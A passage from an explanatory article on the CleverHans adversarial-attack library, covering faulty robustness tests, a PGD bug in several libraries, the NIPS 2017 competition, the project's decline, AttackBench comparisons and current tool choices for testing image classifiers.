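Pintor and colleagues also repeated and corrected the original tests of other defenses:

| Defense | Main weakness in the test | Original test | Corrected test |
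|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanished | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Gradients were noisy | 67% | 9% |
| Random changes to the input | Gradients were noisy | 32% | 0% |
| Several deliberately different networks | PGD took only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector that checks nearby inputs | PGD lacked the sign function | 77% | 1% |
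| Detector with an extra "reject" class | PGD lacked the sign function | 75% | 3% |

A reader could have made the same mistake of leaving out the sign function by copying the formula in the CleverHans reports. The table doesn't show how common bad tests are, because the group mostly picked defenses that other researchers had already broken. For comparison, the group also tested an adversarially trained model, which kept 48 percent accuracy with no indication that the test was faulty.

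### A fault in PGD itself

Pintor and colleagues also found a bug in CleverHans's PGD code. PGD changes an image step by step, and an image that fools the model at step 25 may no longer fool it at step 40. The attack should return the successful version, but in CleverHans 4.0.0 it returned the last one, even if that one didn't fool the model. The PGD code in three other popular libraries, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks, had the same bug.

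Suppose that, out of 100 images, 60 fool the model at the last step and 8 others fool it only at an earlier step. The library reports a robust accuracy of 40 percent, but the attack found adversarial examples for 68 images, so the score should be 32 percent.

Pintor and colleagues found discarded successes on 23 percent of the images for k-winners-take-all, 33 percent for the defense that changes inputs at random, and none for the adversarially trained model. The fault therefore seems to matter most for models with noisy gradients, on which PGD is already least reliable.

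The CleverHans maintainers have not released a fix. Ecosyste.ms still lists v4.0.0 as the latest release, so anyone who installs the library in the usual way gets the faulty code. Testers can change the loop so that it saves each success. They can also work around the fault without editing the library, by running PGD with, for example, 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps and counting an image as fooled if any run succeeds. This may still miss some successes, but it can't make the model look more robust than the 40-step run alone.

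### What a reader should check

By 2019, Papernot and Goodfellow wanted much more evidence of robustness than a high score from CleverHans. That year they published a set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, with Carlini, Athalye and five others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions CleverHans as a help with reproducible research, but says that running even the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough. Researchers developed those attacks against older defenses, and a new defense may stop them for superficial reasons.

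The guidelines therefore call for an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defense. The tester works out why existing attacks fail and changes them accordingly, as Carlini and Wagner did when they divided the logits by T. In *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work. According to Pintor and colleagues, Tramèr's group had found faulty tests in 13 defenses, all published after the guidelines.

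Pintor and colleagues automated part of the checking. Their software warns the tester about problems such as zero gradients, successful adversarial examples that the attack found but discarded, and attacks that stop too soon. They acknowledge that a test can pass all these checks and still overestimate robustness, and that choosing a better loss usually requires a person.

Readers can do some checking without any software if a paper reports enough results. The guidelines list several comparisons that should come out a certain way:

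| Comparison | What should happen | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps against one step | Many steps fool more images | The multi-step attack is probably faulty |
| Twice as many steps | Few or no additional images are fooled | The original attack stopped too soon |
| A larger budget | The attack never does worse | The attack is probably faulty |
| No limit on the change | The attack always succeeds | The attack is missing examples that must exist |
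| Attacks with and without gradients | The attack with gradients does better | The defense is probably masking gradients |
| Direct attack against examples from a similar model | The direct attack does better | The defense is probably masking gradients |

CleverHans includes SPSA, which can serve as the gradient-free attack. It is less useful against randomized defenses, which often defeat gradient-free attacks. For those defenses, the guidelines recommend first turning off the randomness to confirm that the attack works, then averaging over many random choices.

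An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. Pintor and colleagues tried this test on ten images for each of six published robust models. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of the ten. They regarded the published scores as unreliable but didn't work out how much lower the correct ones would be.

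Researchers also have to combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, robust accuracy is 60 percent under each attack, and the average is also 60 percent. But an attacker can try both, which leaves only 30 images classified correctly.

DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, made this mistake and several others. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) pointed out that its developers had averaged results over different attacks and even different norms. They had also generated the adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defended models on them, which shows only whether the examples transfer. DeepSec also reported that an attacker with a budget of 0.6 on MNIST did worse than one with 0.2, which should have been a warning.

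DeepSec also supports the original case for a shared library. Its developers wrote their own version of JSMA, which succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the CleverHans version. Their FGSM succeeded 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for Carlini's version on the same model. Carlini, who had contributed to CleverHans, objected that they could have checked their code against the correct versions already in the library. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the small differences in DeepSec's tables may have been due to chance.

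A paper should also report accuracy on clean images and come with the code and the trained model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the ICLR defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against treating its checklist as a pass mark, since a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses fail some items. It also recommends looking for later attacks on the same defense and using the lowest accuracy found. If a defense was reported at 99 percent accuracy and a later attack reduced that to 80 percent, the score is 80 percent. The lack of a later attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the paper estimates that only one paper re-examines existing defenses for every ten that propose new ones.

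## Use in research, releases and decline

In 2017 Google Brain, an AI research group, organized a competition that encouraged researchers to attack other people's defenses. The competition is the best-documented use of CleverHans, which included code for it.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran them against each other. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe one track for non-targeted attacks, one for targeted attacks and one for defenses. The final round, in October 2017, went like this:

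1. The organizers took 5,000 photographs that no team had seen and divided them into batches of 100. They gave each batch a random max-norm budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255.
2. Each attack altered the photographs, with 500 seconds for each batch. The organizers cut back any change that went over the budget.
3. Each defense classified the altered photographs and earned a point for every correct answer. A non-targeted attack earned a point for every wrong answer, and a targeted attack only when the defense gave the chosen wrong label.

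The attackers couldn't look inside the defenses or send them trial images, so they had to rely on transfer from their own models. The final round had 107 defenses and 156 attacks. Attacks that left any image unprocessed didn't count toward the defenses' scores, and the published totals imply that 145 of the 156 counted.

| Defense | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
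|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline, an adversarially trained network | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defense performed very well on average, but one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8 percent. Kurakin and colleagues calculated worst-case accuracy only after the competition, and the entry in 24th place would have won by that measure.

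The last column is more useful for judging robustness than the average over 145 attacks, because weak attacks raise a defense's average. About 40 percent of the submitted attacks were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues considered those much weaker than the others. Even 53.6 percent is probably too high, since a real attacker could choose a different attack for each image and might know how the defense works.

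The competition's winner, a team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL, trained a second network to remove the perturbation before the classifier saw the image. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained this network on images from 14 kinds of attack. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledged that defenses of this type had failed against attackers who knew about them, but attackers in the competition did not know about TSAIL's defense.

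TSAIL also won both attack tracks with its momentum attack. The non-targeted version fooled the defenses 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent for the organizers' FGSM baseline. CleverHans included the momentum attack by June 2018. Yinpeng Dong of TSAIL co-wrote the library's technical report that year, as did Cihang Xie and Zhishuai Zhang of the second-placed defense team.

CleverHans included starter files for competitors, and its examples folder later held scripts from the organizers' system for running submissions. The library also had an interface to a challenge from Madry's group and a sample attack for the Robust Vision Benchmark. Jonas Rauber, a co-organizer of the benchmark, had developed the rival library Foolbox and also contributed code to CleverHans. He and a CleverHans maintainer were both among the organizers of the 2018 *Adversarial Vision Challenge*.

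### From OpenAI to Toronto

CleverHans' release notes show frequent work until late 2018 and very little afterward:

| Release | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First public release | 19 September 2016 | FGSM and adversarial training |
| v1.0.0 | 23 November 2016 | JSMA; fixes that changed benchmark scores |
| v2.0.0 | 23 August 2017 | One interface for all attacks; Carlini-Wagner; competition starter files |
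| v2.1.0 | 18 June 2018 | SPSA; more competition code |
| v3.0.0 | 21 November 2018 | Stronger attacks; partial PyTorch support |
| v3.0.1 | 27 November 2018 | Fixes to PGD and SPSA |
| v3.1.0 | 1 February, probably 2021 | Last release for TensorFlow 1 and Python 2 |
| v4.0.0 | 24 July 2021 | Support for JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 only |

The release year of v3.1.0 is uncertain, but it can't be 2019. That version included trial versions of the attacks for JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, and in August 2019 a user was still asking for a release with them, in order to write tutorials that people could run in a browser without a developer's setup (Antillon, 2019). Carlini pointed to the instructions for installing the unreleased code. The gap between v3.0.1 and v3.1.0 therefore lasted at least 14 months, and probably 26.

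Three people wrote the first technical report in 2016, and the citation for the 2018 version lists 25 authors. The README credits 47 people with at least 100 lines of code each. But by Ecosyste.ms' count, Goodfellow and Papernot made just over half of the project's 2,476 commits, or saved changes to the code.

The repository moved along with its founders. It began under OpenAI's name on GitHub. By June 2018 it was under TensorFlow's, and the README listed both founders at Google Brain. It now belongs to the CleverHans Lab, Papernot's research group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The lab took its name from the library but works on the security and privacy of machine learning in general. Its home page currently features research on computer worms that use AI agents.

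Version 4.0.0 was largely a new library. The developers rewrote attacks for three frameworks and moved the TensorFlow 1 code into a separate folder. They left the folder for current examples empty, with a note inviting users to contribute some.

### How the project went quiet

The README still describes CleverHans as "under continual development". The activity figures don't support this:

| Date | Activity |
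|---|---|
| 24 July 2021 | Latest release |
| 10 April 2024 | Last upload of code to the repository |
| 11 August 2025 | No commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days |
| September 2025 | 6,354 GitHub stars; about 1,700 downloads a month |
| May 2026 | 6,426 GitHub stars; 209 downloads a week |

The first four rows come from Snyk, which rates software packages, and Ecosyste.ms. The download figure in the fourth row appeared on an Ecosyste.ms index page in 2026, but the data seem to date from about September 2025. In the last row, the star count comes from SourcePulse and the download figure from Depscope, which both track open-source projects.

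GitHub stars are a poor guide to current use. Users star a project once, much like bookmarking it, and rarely remove the star, so the total keeps rising after people stop using the software. In May 2025, ClickHouse's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 5,200 stars for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another attack library. That was about a thousand fewer than CleverHans had, but ART had 33,000 downloads a month. A year later, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 27,716 downloads in 30 days, roughly thirty times as many as CleverHans. Some of these downloads come from automated test systems, so they don't translate directly into users.

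The README and release notes document two changes that could have slowed work on CleverHans, though neither gives a reason for the slowdown. The project had to abandon the framework it was built on, and both founders stopped maintaining it. The current README lists Jonas Guan as the contact.

The loss of maintainers' time seems the more important of the two, though this is an inference. On the developers' Google Groups mailing list, Goodfellow appears in at least 21 of the 30 latest threads, often answering beginners' questions, but in none after 4 January 2019. (The list isn't a complete record, because the developers had started directing support questions to Stack Overflow.) Code for the new frameworks existed by August 2019, when Antillon asked for it, and v4.0.0 came out almost two years later. That delay seems more likely to have come from a shortage of people than from a technical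 obstacle.

The rewrite probably contributed to the decline, because supporting three frameworks means writing and testing each attack up to three times. According to the README, the maintainers were giving priority to PyTorch. Newer tools probably drew users away as well, but the download figures can't show whether the loss of users caused development to stop or resulted from it.

### How good are its attacks?

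*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the best recent comparison of attack libraries, tested 102 implementations of attacks. These came from six libraries, including CleverHans, and from the attacks' original designers. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, so an attack that used one forward and one backward pass per step could take up to 1,000 steps.

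The benchmark compares each attack with the best result that any attack found. For every image, the testers recorded the smallest change that fooled the model. They then plotted the model's accuracy at each budget and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The score is

(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the best results combined)

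where ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined results bring accuracy to zero. Suppose a model gets two images right, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 2 and 4. The area for the best results is then 3. An attack that needs changes of 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, and its score is (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 3), or 50 percent. The attack fooled the model on both images, so a plain success rate would have hidden the difference.

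CleverHans did "not consistently appear among the top-performing attacks", and neither did the ART and DeepRobust libraries. But the published results for CleverHans cover only its FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, so they are limited evidence about the library as a whole. They omit its PGD attack, which most testers would want to know about.

CleverHans' max-norm FGSM averaged 62.9 percent over five CIFAR-10 models, among the lowest scores in the benchmark. Four other libraries' versions of FGSM got the same score on every model, to the decimal, so the low average doesn't indicate a fault in CleverHans' code. FGSM takes one step, and even with a search for the right perturbation budget it used only about 60 of the 2,000 passes allowed. The best max-norm attack, a form of APGD, averaged 97.6 percent.

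The Carlini-Wagner attack is a better test of the code because the libraries' versions of it differ. Under the Euclidean norm, CleverHans' version scored over 95 percent on three of the five models, but only 61.2 percent on the k-winners-take-all defense and 44.0 percent on a model with a certified defense, which has a proof of robustness to small changes. It averaged 78.3 percent across the five, close to Foolbox's 78.6 and well above ART's 69.4. Another library, AdvLib, had the highest average, at 81.8. The testers had to shorten most versions of this attack to fit the limit on passes, so the scores may not match what users get with the default settings.

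AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds, even if the library would have returned a worse one. This allows a fair comparison of search methods, but it hides faults such as the one in CleverHans' PGD.

The same attack can perform very differently from one library to another. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9 percent with its designers' code and about 26 percent with ART's. By default, ART started the attack from five random points instead of one and used up its passes too early. A user who set no limit on passes might never notice the problem. On ImageNet, the designers' own max-norm APGD scored 39.1 percent, while AdvLib's version, which had a different default loss, scored 97 percent. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warned against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them, especially where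 safety or regulation is at stake.

The rankings deserve some caution because several AttackBench authors were ranking their own work. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed wrote AdvLib, the library that did so well, and members of the AttackBench group designed the top attacks for the L0 and Euclidean norms. The scoring rule doesn't obviously favor anyone, and the code is public, so other researchers can rerun the tests.

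### Which tool to use now

For a new project, CleverHans is hard to recommend. The main alternatives do different jobs, and a tester may need more than one of them:

| Tool | What it is for | Signs of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | A standard robustness score for an image classifier | Researchers still reported scores with it in 2026 |
| RobustBench | Comparing a model with published ones, or obtaining robust models to test | Newest ranked model dates from 2024 |
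| Foolbox | Running many different attacks in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | Redesigned in 2020; AttackBench used it in 2024 but found that one attack could crash |
| ART | Wider security testing | Version 1.20.1 came out in July 2025 |
| CleverHans | Reproducing older results | No release since July 2021 |

Someone who needs a max-norm score for an ordinary image classifier should start with AutoAttack. It includes APGD, which ranked first for that norm in AttackBench, and it has fewer settings to get wrong. Its scores can also be compared with those on RobustBench. If the model has an unusual defense, the tester still has to design an adaptive attack, and Foolbox or AdvLib may be more convenient for that.

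ART suits a security team with broader concerns. According to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, it can also look for adversarial inputs and for poisoned training data, which an attacker has tampered with before training. It has the clearest record of recent maintenance of the five, but its APGD result is a good reason to check the default settings.

CleverHans is still the right choice for reproducing results obtained with it. The old code in the current repository is v3.1.0, so reproducing a result from a 2.x release requires installing that release separately. The old code also needs old versions of TensorFlow and Python. In 2018, CleverHans' developers tested it with TensorFlow 1.8 and 1.9 and Python 2.7 and 3.5.

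Such an installation is best kept separate from other work. An automated security check in August 2025 found 447 known vulnerabilities linked to the repository. Snyk found none in CleverHans itself, so the vulnerabilities probably come from old versions of the packages it depends on.

A researcher who reproduces an old score this way confirms only the original measurement. To find out how robust the model is, they should also run AutoAttack on it and report the two results separately.
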